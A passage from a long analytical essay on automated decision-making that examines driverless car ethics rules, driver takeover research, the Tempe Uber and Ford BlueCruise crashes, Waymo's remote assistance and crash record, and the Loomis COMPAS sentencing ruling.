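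Public debate about driverless cars has often focused on a much rarer kind of choice. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The equivalent question for a car is whom it should hit if it cannot avoid hitting someone.

An ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry addressed this in 2017. Its 20 rules cover much more than crashes, and one of them says that governments should license automated driving only if it promises to cause less harm than human drivers. On unavoidable accidents, the commission said that:

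- protecting people comes before protecting animals or property;
- software must not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition;
- nobody may offset one victim against another, although programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable;
- people who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice those who do not.

It also thought that no one could program true life-or-death dilemmas in a way that was beyond ethical dispute.

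The 2021 law adopted part of this. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), the provision requires a system designed to avoid and reduce damage and to give human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid injuring someone, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. The provision does not specify whether a car should hit one person to save five. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* refers to the law's "(non-)regulation" of dilemmas. The federal government (Bundesregierung) defended a general framework as more suitable because any list of particular dilemmas would be incomplete.

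A common objection is that such dilemmas almost never happen and distract from ordinary risks. A car that can confidently choose whom to hit could usually have braked earlier, and engineers can save more lives by improving speed and lane position. Von Ungern-Sternberg accepts that the trolley problem seems academic, but replies that some crashes will still happen and that crash software will have to work with probabilities. She imagines a car that must hit one of two cyclists, only one of them wearing a helmet. Aiming for the one more likely to survive would punish that cyclist for wearing a helmet.

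A better reply is that ordinary driving also distributes risk between people. Suppose a car has two metres of free space to divide between a cyclist on its right and oncoming traffic on its left. Giving the cyclist more room raises its own passengers' risk of a head-on crash. If someone chose a slightly narrower gap that raised the chance of hitting a cyclist by one in ten million on each pass, a fleet that passed cyclists 100 million times a year would hit about ten more of them a year, though no one would have chosen which ten.

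So the objection is right about where most of the harm lies, but the moral question remains. Germany's provision on unavoidable harm barely addresses these everyday margins. An ordinary traffic rule addresses them more directly by requiring drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist in town. A driverless car without enough space has to wait, which delays its passengers and the traffic behind.

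### Choices made before the journey

In the case of the broken-down truck, most of the legal judgment can move from the driver to the people who design the car and the regulators who approve it. They can decide which rule takes priority, how much spare time the car needs to cross the line and whether a human must approve the crossing. The car still has to recognise a stalled truck or a police officer. But if a model has learned from human drivers to edge across the line, perhaps nobody in particular decided when that was justified.

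Deciding beforehand how a car should respond in a crash has advantages. A driver about to crash has a fraction of a second to react, while a legislature or a design team can take months, consult other people and test the result. Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that governments should set the rules for crash software because they can balance the interests of different road users and are accountable to voters. Courts have mostly had to judge extreme situations after they happened.

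The disadvantage is that designers must anticipate the facts. They can partly avoid this by keeping cars away from places the cars handle badly. NHTSA reported that after some Waymo cars drove into standing water, the company tightened its weather limits and changed its maps as a temporary fix. According to another NHTSA notice, the company restricted freeway driving when other Waymo cars risked entering closed construction zones. The German bill similarly suggests excluding some level crossings without barriers. Such limits are often sensible, but they work only for hazards that someone can foresee and put on a map or in a forecast.

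Automated driving also shifts control over the meaning of a legal standard from drivers and courts to companies. When a legislature writes "careful and prudent", drivers interpret the words and courts correct their interpretations in public. If a company turns those words into a two-second margin, people outside it may never learn the number. Worldcrunch objects that people can interpret, debate and even break a law, whereas program code simply takes effect.

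Regulators could recover some of that control. Tsipursky argues that they should require evidence that a car recognises unusual situations, takes a safe default action and lets authorised people intervene, but don't need to read every line of its software. NHTSA is developing the first US federal performance standards for automated vehicles, which could include tests of these abilities. The standards could also require companies to disclose the margins their cars use. Otherwise, the two-second margin might become public only after a car had crossed the line and hit someone, and by then thousands of other cars would have been using it for months.

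## Can a driver supervise a car that drives itself?

Engineers cannot foresee every hazard, so many carmakers rely on the person in the driver's seat to handle the rest. Supervised driving is comparable to algorithmic assistance in court, but a supervised car, unlike a draft ruling, keeps going unless the human intervenes. A driver who stops paying attention may therefore see no consequences until the system makes a mistake.

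### Seconds to take over

On a clear highway the system may need no help for hours, and the driver's attention drifts. When the system misses a hazard, the driver has to look up, see the hazard, realise that the car isn't responding to it, choose whether to brake or steer, and act. Someone driving an ordinary car never has to work out whether it is about to brake by itself. A supervising driver who waits to find out has less room to avoid the hazard, since at 70 mph the car covers 31 metres a second.

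Researchers usually study an easier task, in which the car sounds an alert and the driver takes over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on this task in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. Takeover time runs from the alert to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It averaged 2.72 seconds in one analysis they describe, which covered 520 cases, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from another set of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers.

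Urgency explains some of this range, because drivers respond faster when a crash is close. Demanding tasks, such as reading, tend to slow them down. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Some of the slowest drivers may have taken longer because they had no reason to hurry.

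Some drivers need much longer than average to take over, even when they try, so a car that allows only the average time will give many of them too little. If 1% of drivers need longer than the car allows, the driver will not take over in time in 1,000 of every 100,000 alerts.

These figures probably make supervised driving look safer than it is, because a Level 2 system may alert the driver very late or not at all. In the road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one car alerted the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another did so 0.47 seconds before. Even the fastest study average among the 520 cases, 0.69 seconds, would have been too slow.

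### The Tempe crash

Uber was developing a system to drive set routes by itself, but its test cars carried a safety driver with much the same duties as a driver at Level 2. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on Elaine Herzberg's death, corrects some details of the preliminary account described earlier. The car was travelling at about 44 mph at night as Herzberg pushed her bicycle across a road with working street lights.

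| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her | Looking down |
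| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second pause before any braking | Looking down |
| 1 | Still pausing | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the driver took the wheel | Began to steer |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to predict that she would keep crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such people, and their training covered these encounters, so the drivers had probably been compensating for this gap for some time.

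Uber had removed several other protections. The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Uber's software could use only about three-quarters of the braking force available on that road. The one-second pause was meant to prevent needless hard braking after false alarms, and the driver got no alert when it began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

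The only remaining safeguard was the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose phone was streaming a television show. Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

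The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Streaming a show for the whole trip looks more like a decision not to do the job. But Uber had caught 18 other drivers breaking its phone rule in under a year, though its managers rarely checked the cabin video, so the problem went beyond one person. About five months before the crash, Uber also cut each car's crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

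Prosecutors treated the company and the driver differently. An Arizona county attorney's office found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, according to WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019). Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Reuters reporter Shepardson. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023 under an agreement for three years of supervised probation.

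LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the prosecutor said at the hearing that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. The defence said that Vasquez had been reading work messages on another phone, and that without a second employee in the car a crash was only a matter of time. Vasquez's inattention was the most direct cause, but Uber had removed most of the safeguards that could have compensated for it. A civil jury can divide the blame in such cases, as one did in the Benavides case against Tesla.

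### Watching the driver

Many carmakers now use a camera to check whether the driver is looking at the road. Two crashes in early 2024 show how this can fail. In both, a Ford using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph. The crashes killed three people in total. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes what the cameras recorded.

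Ford's monitor treats drivers as distracted once they have looked away for five consecutive seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the count. In San Antonio, the driver spent most of the last five seconds looking at the navigation screen and looked ahead for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The monitor rated him attentive and gave no alert. In Philadelphia, the driver was drunk and probably using her phone. The monitor could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

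The NTSB wants Ford to add up short glances over a longer period and to detect phones in the driver's line of sight. Those changes would probably have produced an alert in San Antonio. But a camera measures where the eyes point, and a driver can look straight at a stopped car while assuming the system will deal with it.

Giving drivers more to do may help. Some Level 2 systems let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the system off. IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, describes a survey about this in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. Drivers with such systems were 40–48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in tense situations, though the survey did not measure what they actually did. The institute also notes that in two of its recent studies, monitoring and reminders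 did not always keep drivers engaged.

### Handing back control at Level 3

At Level 3 the driver can look away until the car prompts them to take over. But a driver who has been reading knows less about the surrounding traffic than one who has been watching it, so the prompt needs to come early, though researchers disagree about how early. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* describes earlier experiments with warnings of five to eight seconds and uses seven in its own.

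A prompt to take over can also come too early. Liang and colleagues found that takeovers go better when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse when they have far too much. A driver may also mistake a very early prompt for a false alarm. They suggest that the car predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a margin. If it predicted four seconds and added three, it would prompt the driver seven seconds before they had to be in control.

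*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that predictions for individual drivers are still unreliable, partly because drivers differ in experience and cognitive ability. *Highly automated driving* found that working memory was the main factor in whether drivers took over successfully, but a car cannot easily measure it.

Even perfect predictions about the driver would not be enough, because the system must also detect its own limits in time. It can do this when a mapped highway is about to end, but not when it has misread a hazard. Uber's software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so a prompt would have come too late for someone reading a book. A Level 3 car therefore has to handle sudden hazards by itself. If it can also stop safely by itself, there is much less need for a human on call.

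Much of the evidence on takeovers comes from simulators, where participants know that researchers are watching and cannot get hurt. Researchers can infer little from it about how owners of Level 3 cars behave after months of uneventful trips.

### Do supervised cars crash less?

If supervision worked well, cars with Level 2 systems might crash less than similar cars without them. IIHS (2024) found little evidence of this in insurance and police records for BMWs and Nissans. Insurance claims for damage to other vehicles were lower for cars with automatic emergency braking, but adding a Level 2 system made no significant further difference.

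Police records from 17 US states do not clearly show that Nissan's Level 2 system prevents crashes. Nissan Rogues with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, had 54% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without crash-avoidance features. Rogues with the Level 2 system had 62% fewer. But the apparent benefit was the same on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system, as on fast ones. The differences were also greatest in the dark, and Rogues with the Level 2 system were more likely to have good headlights, which may explain some of the reduction.

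The researchers did not know whether the system was on at the time of each crash, and the results do not show that Level 2 systems cause crashes. The newest cars in the study were from 2019, so current systems may do better. The full study, *Convenience or safety system?*, calls for research that accounts for when drivers use these systems. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that NHTSA has stepped up its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a newer supervised system, after a series of crashes. A series of crashes can reveal a defect, but without mileage figures it cannot show whether the cars crash more often than others.

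### The machine as backup

The evidence is much better for systems that leave the human driving. Automatic emergency braking does nothing until a crash is close, and a lane-departure warning sounds only when the car drifts. The driver still has to steer and watch the road, and so has less reason to stop paying attention. IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* reports that collision warnings combined with automatic braking halved rear-end crashes, while warnings alone cut them by 27%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the automatic braking.

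More recent insurance data also support brief intervention. Axios reports that property damage claims were 13% lower for cars with automatic emergency braking and up to 39% lower for cars with a larger bundle of features. The larger figure is weaker evidence because the bundle includes adaptive cruise control, which works continuously.

A machine suits the backup role because it does not get bored and can brake within a fraction of a second. Suppose ordinary drivers miss 10 hazards in every million, and automatic braking catches half of them, leaving 5. If a driving system misses 20, its human supervisor has to catch 15 to match that. If the system improves and misses only 10, the supervisor needs to catch only 5, but will have even less reason to stay alert. A supervised system can still miss fewer hazards than a driver with automatic braking if the system is good enough, so the case against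 supervision depends on how often drivers catch the system's mistakes.

The Tempe car had both kinds of backup, but Uber relied on the human. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the results may be optimistic. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and kept Volvo's braking on during tests, which suggests it could have solved the interference problem earlier.

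Automatic braking also has gaps. Designers limit it to avoid false alarms, since a car that brakes hard for a road sign may cause a crash behind it. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current emergency braking to respond to a stationary car at highway speed in the dark. For the same reason, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. These gaps may do no harm when a human is driving attentively. In both Ford crashes, the vehicle just ahead had swerved round the stopped cars, though in Philadelphia its driver then lost control and hit a barrier. With BlueCruise on, steering, cruise control and emergency braking relied on many of the same sensors, and the drivers who could have stepped in were not watching the road.

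Better braking would close part of this gap. From September 2029, a US rule is due to require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. The NTSB calculated that braking from the same distance would have cut the impact speed in the San Antonio crash from 74 mph to about 39 mph. According to a study it cites, that would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

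Courts could use software as a backup too. A judge would decide the case and write the ruling, and the software would then check it for errors such as a citation to a nonexistent case, a miscounted deadline or a sentence above the legal maximum. The judge would keep practising legal reasoning, and a false alarm would usually waste only a few minutes. China's warnings about unusual sentences suit this role less well, because an unusual sentence can still be right.

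## What do humans still decide when a car has no driver?

The company that runs a driverless taxi still employs people who make decisions about its trips, though nobody sits in the car ready to brake. Suppose a storm brings a tree down across most of a street. The car stops and sends a request for help to a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and suggests a path past the tree. The car checks that the path is clear before taking it. If the car can't move, a field crew fetches it. If trees are falling all over the city, managers can take the whole fleet off the road, and engineers may later change the software so the cars need less help in the next storm.

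### Remote assistance and remote driving

A remote assistant gives the car information or advice, while a remote driver steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance. In February and March 2026, seven American companies described their remote operations in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. The replies summarised here were published together, starting with the one from Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks.

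| Company | What remote workers can do | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve choices outside the car's usual behaviour | Michigan |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | United States |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
| Tesla | Suggest a path, nudge the car, drive it at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Texas and California |

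Only Tesla says that its remote workers may drive the car, and they can take control only when it is stopped or barely moving. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. It lets a specialist prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo says it has never used this tool outside training.

A delay in the connection matters much more for remote driving than for advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says some research suggests remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 0.3 seconds. A car travelling at 10 mph covers about 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla gave no figures for its delays. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 0.15 seconds for the company's American centres and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. Markey's office treats the difference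 as a safety risk, but a worker who needs several seconds to understand a scene adds far more delay than the distance does.

The senator's office has a better point about licences. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo trains them in local American road rules and keeps its most complex work, such as responding to collisions and dealing with police, for a team in the United States. These measures may be enough, but an assistant who misunderstands an unusual American road sign could still affect what a car does.

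### How often the cars ask for help

All seven companies refused to say how often their cars need remote assistance. Waymo called its figures a trade secret but said its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before anyone answers.

Staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on how often cars get human help. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an assistant worked. If each answer took 30 seconds and the assistants never paused, they could answer one request about every three miles. The true rate is presumably much lower, since the company needs spare staff for busy periods, but these figures don't show whether a typical car gets help on every trip or once a month.

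Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive. This is partly right, because some requests only involve a worker checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. But the companies could report how often a worker's answer changes what the car does, which would show outsiders much more clearly how much people still decide.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes crash data covering 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. At the rate Waymo calculates for human drivers, they would have had about 1,020 crashes with a reported injury over the same distance. Waymo's cars had about 180, which is 82% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

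The reduction varied by type of crash:

| Type of crash with an injury | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

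Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A driverless car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front, but it can do less about a human driver who hits it from behind.

Chance could not plausibly explain reductions this large. If we treat the human rate as exact, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 85% for the fall in injury crashes. The interval for serious-injury crashes is wider, about 85% to 99%, because Waymo had only about three, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. An earlier paper by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and gave an interval of 87% to 99% for the fall in intersection injury crashes.

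These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark. Waymo builds this benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile. For injury crashes, it also adds an estimate for the 32% that Americans don't report to the police. Without that addition, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

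### An independent check

The obvious objection is that Waymo is evaluating its own performance. Peer-reviewed journals have published its methods, and anyone can download the data, but the company still chose how to make the comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurance-funded institute IIHS, makes the comparison differently.

Until June 2025, US regulators required driverless car companies to report tiny bumps that a human driver would never mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which worked against the companies. Waymo's cars without a human driver had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, up to the end of 2024.

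Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%). The researchers had to judge what a reasonable person would report, and they relied on Waymo for both the mileage and the crash descriptions. Even so, the study is good evidence that Waymo's apparent advantage does not come from the choice of benchmark.

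The benchmark affects the size of that advantage, especially in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area without weighting its busiest districts more heavily, and they did not add unreported crashes. On their figures, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with 90% fewer on Waymo's own figures. Their estimate rests on only a handful of crashes, but it is a reason not to treat the company's percentages as exact.

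### Other criticisms of the comparison

A company that runs driverless cars can choose where they go. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's data come only from urban roads that the company has already mapped. Comparing its cars with human drivers in the same places answers much of this objection, but does not show how the cars would perform in snowy towns or on country roads. Waymo's figures also exclude freeways. Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, reports that in November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered an active construction closure. A low crash rate on city streets could not have shown whether the cars were safe on freeways.

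Time and weather may also distort the comparison. Waymo has no hourly mileage data for human drivers, so it can't adjust for crashes being more common late at night. If its taxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the benchmark crash rate is too low and the comparison is unfair to Waymo. The comparison is unfair to human drivers if they keep driving during a flood while Waymo suspends service.

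The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo drives as well as a sober, attentive person. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows how they would change safety on today's roads. That is a fair answer for a city deciding whether to allow the service, but a careful driver deciding whether to take a taxi might want a higher standard. Waymo also cites insurance research in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent car models, so better vehicles don't seem to explain the difference.

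Driverless cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt in a crash. Teoh and colleagues found that the car was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. Waymo points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with inflated airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes did. Empty cars may therefore explain part of the fall in injuries, but probably not most of it.

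Deaths are harder to assess because they are rare. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were involved in a fatal crash about once in 45 million miles, so the absence of one in Waymo's 50 million miles meant little. At the same rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected by June 2026, so a useful comparison may soon be possible. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a separate finding on deaths, and combines them with serious injuries.

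Driverless taxis could also add traffic. Waymo replies that its service would have to raise total mileage by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. This understates its case, because its injury crash rate is 18% of the human rate, so it would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes rose. But a passenger who would otherwise have walked or caught a bus adds driving without replacing any, and Waymo's crash rates don't measure how often this happens.

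This evidence applies only to Waymo, not to Tesla, Zoox or any other company. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because the others publish little or no mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around this gap by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to US regulators, but the mix doesn't show how often each company's cars crash, so a company with a typical mix could still have a very high crash rate.

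### Stalled cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they drove through 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. More than 800 Waymo cars drove in the affected area during the outage, and their requests overwhelmed the staff.

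Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, the company said the surge had delayed both its replies to the cars and its answers on the hotline for emergency crews. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's governing board, described fire trucks and buses "stuck behind helpless Waymos".

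Suppose 70 assistants each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they can handle 140 a minute. If 40 cars ask for help in an ordinary minute, somebody can answer immediately. If a power cut makes 700 cars ask at once, the last one waits five minutes, possibly in the middle of an intersection. A company can share a few assistants among thousands of cars only if those cars mostly need help at different times.

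Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, though people had also designed the cars to ask for confirmation at signals they could usually handle. The outage also knocked out mobile phone networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Waymo told Markey in a letter that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a safe place to pull over, but many of its cars stopped in the road that day.

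Waymo said it would update its software, but its cars stalled again on 4 July 2026. *После сбоев Waymo США хотят ввести единые правила для роботакси* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that dozens of them stopped on San Francisco's roads during the Independence Day celebrations, and that some needed a tow because their batteries had run down in the traffic.

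Police officers and firefighters have done some of the field crews' work. San Francisco officials and Waymo agreed at the March hearing that the company relied too heavily on emergency workers to move its disabled cars. A firefighter who has to move a taxi on the way to a fire gets there later.

Crash statistics leave out most of the harm driverless cars cause by delaying emergency crews. Waymo counts a crash in which somebody hits one of its stopped cars, but a patient could die because a stopped car delayed an ambulance, even if there was no crash. To measure this harm, cities would need to record how often and how long driverless cars delay emergency crews, and compare that with the delays human drivers cause.

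### Advice that the car cannot check

All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. In Waymo's example, a remote assistant suggested a path, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path. The car could check the advice because its own sensors showed the danger.

A car is likely to be least able to reject bad advice when it most needs a human, because it is much harder to check an answer the car couldn't work out itself. In the Austin school bus incident, a Waymo car asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active, and the worker wrongly said no. The car presumably asked because it was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Markey's office is right that this incident undermines the companies' assurances.

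One remedy would be to send such questions to two assistants and keep the car stopped unless both said it could go. If each were wrong 1% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 cases, but they would be looking at the same blurred image and might well make the same mistake. The extra work would also lengthen the queue in a power cut, so checking twice makes sense only for a few dangerous situations.

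Tsipursky argues that regulators should know which actions a remote helper can authorise, how the company records them, and how quickly it can withdraw that authority. This information would help investigators find out who made a mistake, but better images and training would do more to prevent a helper from misreading a camera image.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's 2021 law on driverless cars requires each car to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the driving system remotely and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly or drive it.

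At an obstacle such as the broken-down truck described earlier, the car sends the supervisor the information needed to assess its proposed manoeuvre. The car must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor has approved it. The supervisor must also respond when the car reports a fault, and contact the passengers if a problem has made the car stop.

Waymo's remote assistants do similar work, but the company decides which questions reach them and can change this in a software update. Under German law, by contrast, only a human may decide whether the car can break a traffic rule to continue. This is the closest equivalent in driverless cars to a judge's decision to depart from a rule, and it means that an identifiable person has considered the particular case.

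The safeguard has drawbacks, however. If a flood blocked one lane on dozens of streets, every car that needed to cross a solid line would have to wait for approval, and the supervisors could face a queue like the one Waymo's staff faced in San Francisco. If nearly every proposal were sound, they might also start approving them without looking closely, like a judge who signs drafts unread. A sensible compromise would let cars handle common, well-tested exceptions alone and require approval only for unusual ones, though regulators would have to decide which exceptions were common enough.

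### Replacement on the road, people behind the fleet

In ordinary driving, algorithms replace human judgment. No person decides whether a particular Waymo should brake for a particular pedestrian. When the car sends a question to a person and acts on the answer, that person takes part in that one decision, so a single trip can include both replacement and assistance.

It is harder to say whether the cars and their remote assistants complement each other. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistance are acceptably safe together. Waymo's crash data measure that combination, which has fewer crashes than human drivers. To be complementary, the combination must also do better than the car would alone, but no company has published a comparison with cars that had no remote assistance.

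The companies may already have much of the evidence they need to judge whether their assistants reduce errors. Their records could show what the assistant advised and what the car would have done without that advice. Reviewers could then work out which was right in the cases where the two differed. As with judges who override a risk score, the assistants would reduce errors only if they were right in most of those cases.

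Engineers and managers probably affect safety more than remote assistants do, because each of their decisions applies to many cars. Their mistakes and delays therefore do more harm. In the San Francisco power cut, the most important human decision was probably when to take hundreds of cars off the streets.

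## Who answers for a decision made with an algorithm?

Someone harmed by a decision that a human and an algorithm made together may want reasons, a new decision, money, or a penalty for whoever was at fault. The law often makes different people responsible for each. A judge normally has to give a defendant reasons but almost never has to pay damages, while an insurer can pay for a crash that nobody has explained. Some laws try to ensure that a human really makes the decision.

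### A secret risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. Loomis got six years in prison, followed by five under supervision.

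Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its formula as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld his sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the 21 answers about his record that came with the scores, and could argue that other information showed the scores were wrong. This gave him only a limited way to challenge the scores, because he could have pointed out an arrest that never happened but could not have shown that the formula gave his 12 real arrests too much weight.

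The court did restrict what judges may do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider them when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, provided that the score does not determine the answer. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report that includes the scores must warn the judge that:

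- Northpointe keeps the weighting secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies question whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and any such tool needs constant monitoring;
- its designers meant it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. In practice, an appeal court checks whether the judge's other reasons would justify the sentence without the score. The judge who sentenced Loomis said afterwards that he would have imposed "exactly the same" sentence without COMPAS, and the justices concluded that he had given it little or no weight.

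This test helps show whether a sentence is justifiable, but it is a weak check on who or what decided it. The judge made that statement after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and the war-crimes experiment suggests that even an honest judge may not know what swayed the decision. The test is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of a risk score. A court has little reason to use a score that never changes a result, but a score that changes the result in a close case has arguably determined that result.

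It is also hard to see how a judge could separate the forbidden question of whether to imprison someone from the permitted question of whether that person can live safely in the community. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She complained that the justices, who had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, got few answers when they asked how COMPAS worked.

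The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Such a refusal sets no precedent, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. Nicolas Economou, who runs a legal software company, was wrong to say in Scientific American's *Intelligent to a Fault* that the refusal made the ruling "the law of the land".

### When a score counts as the decision

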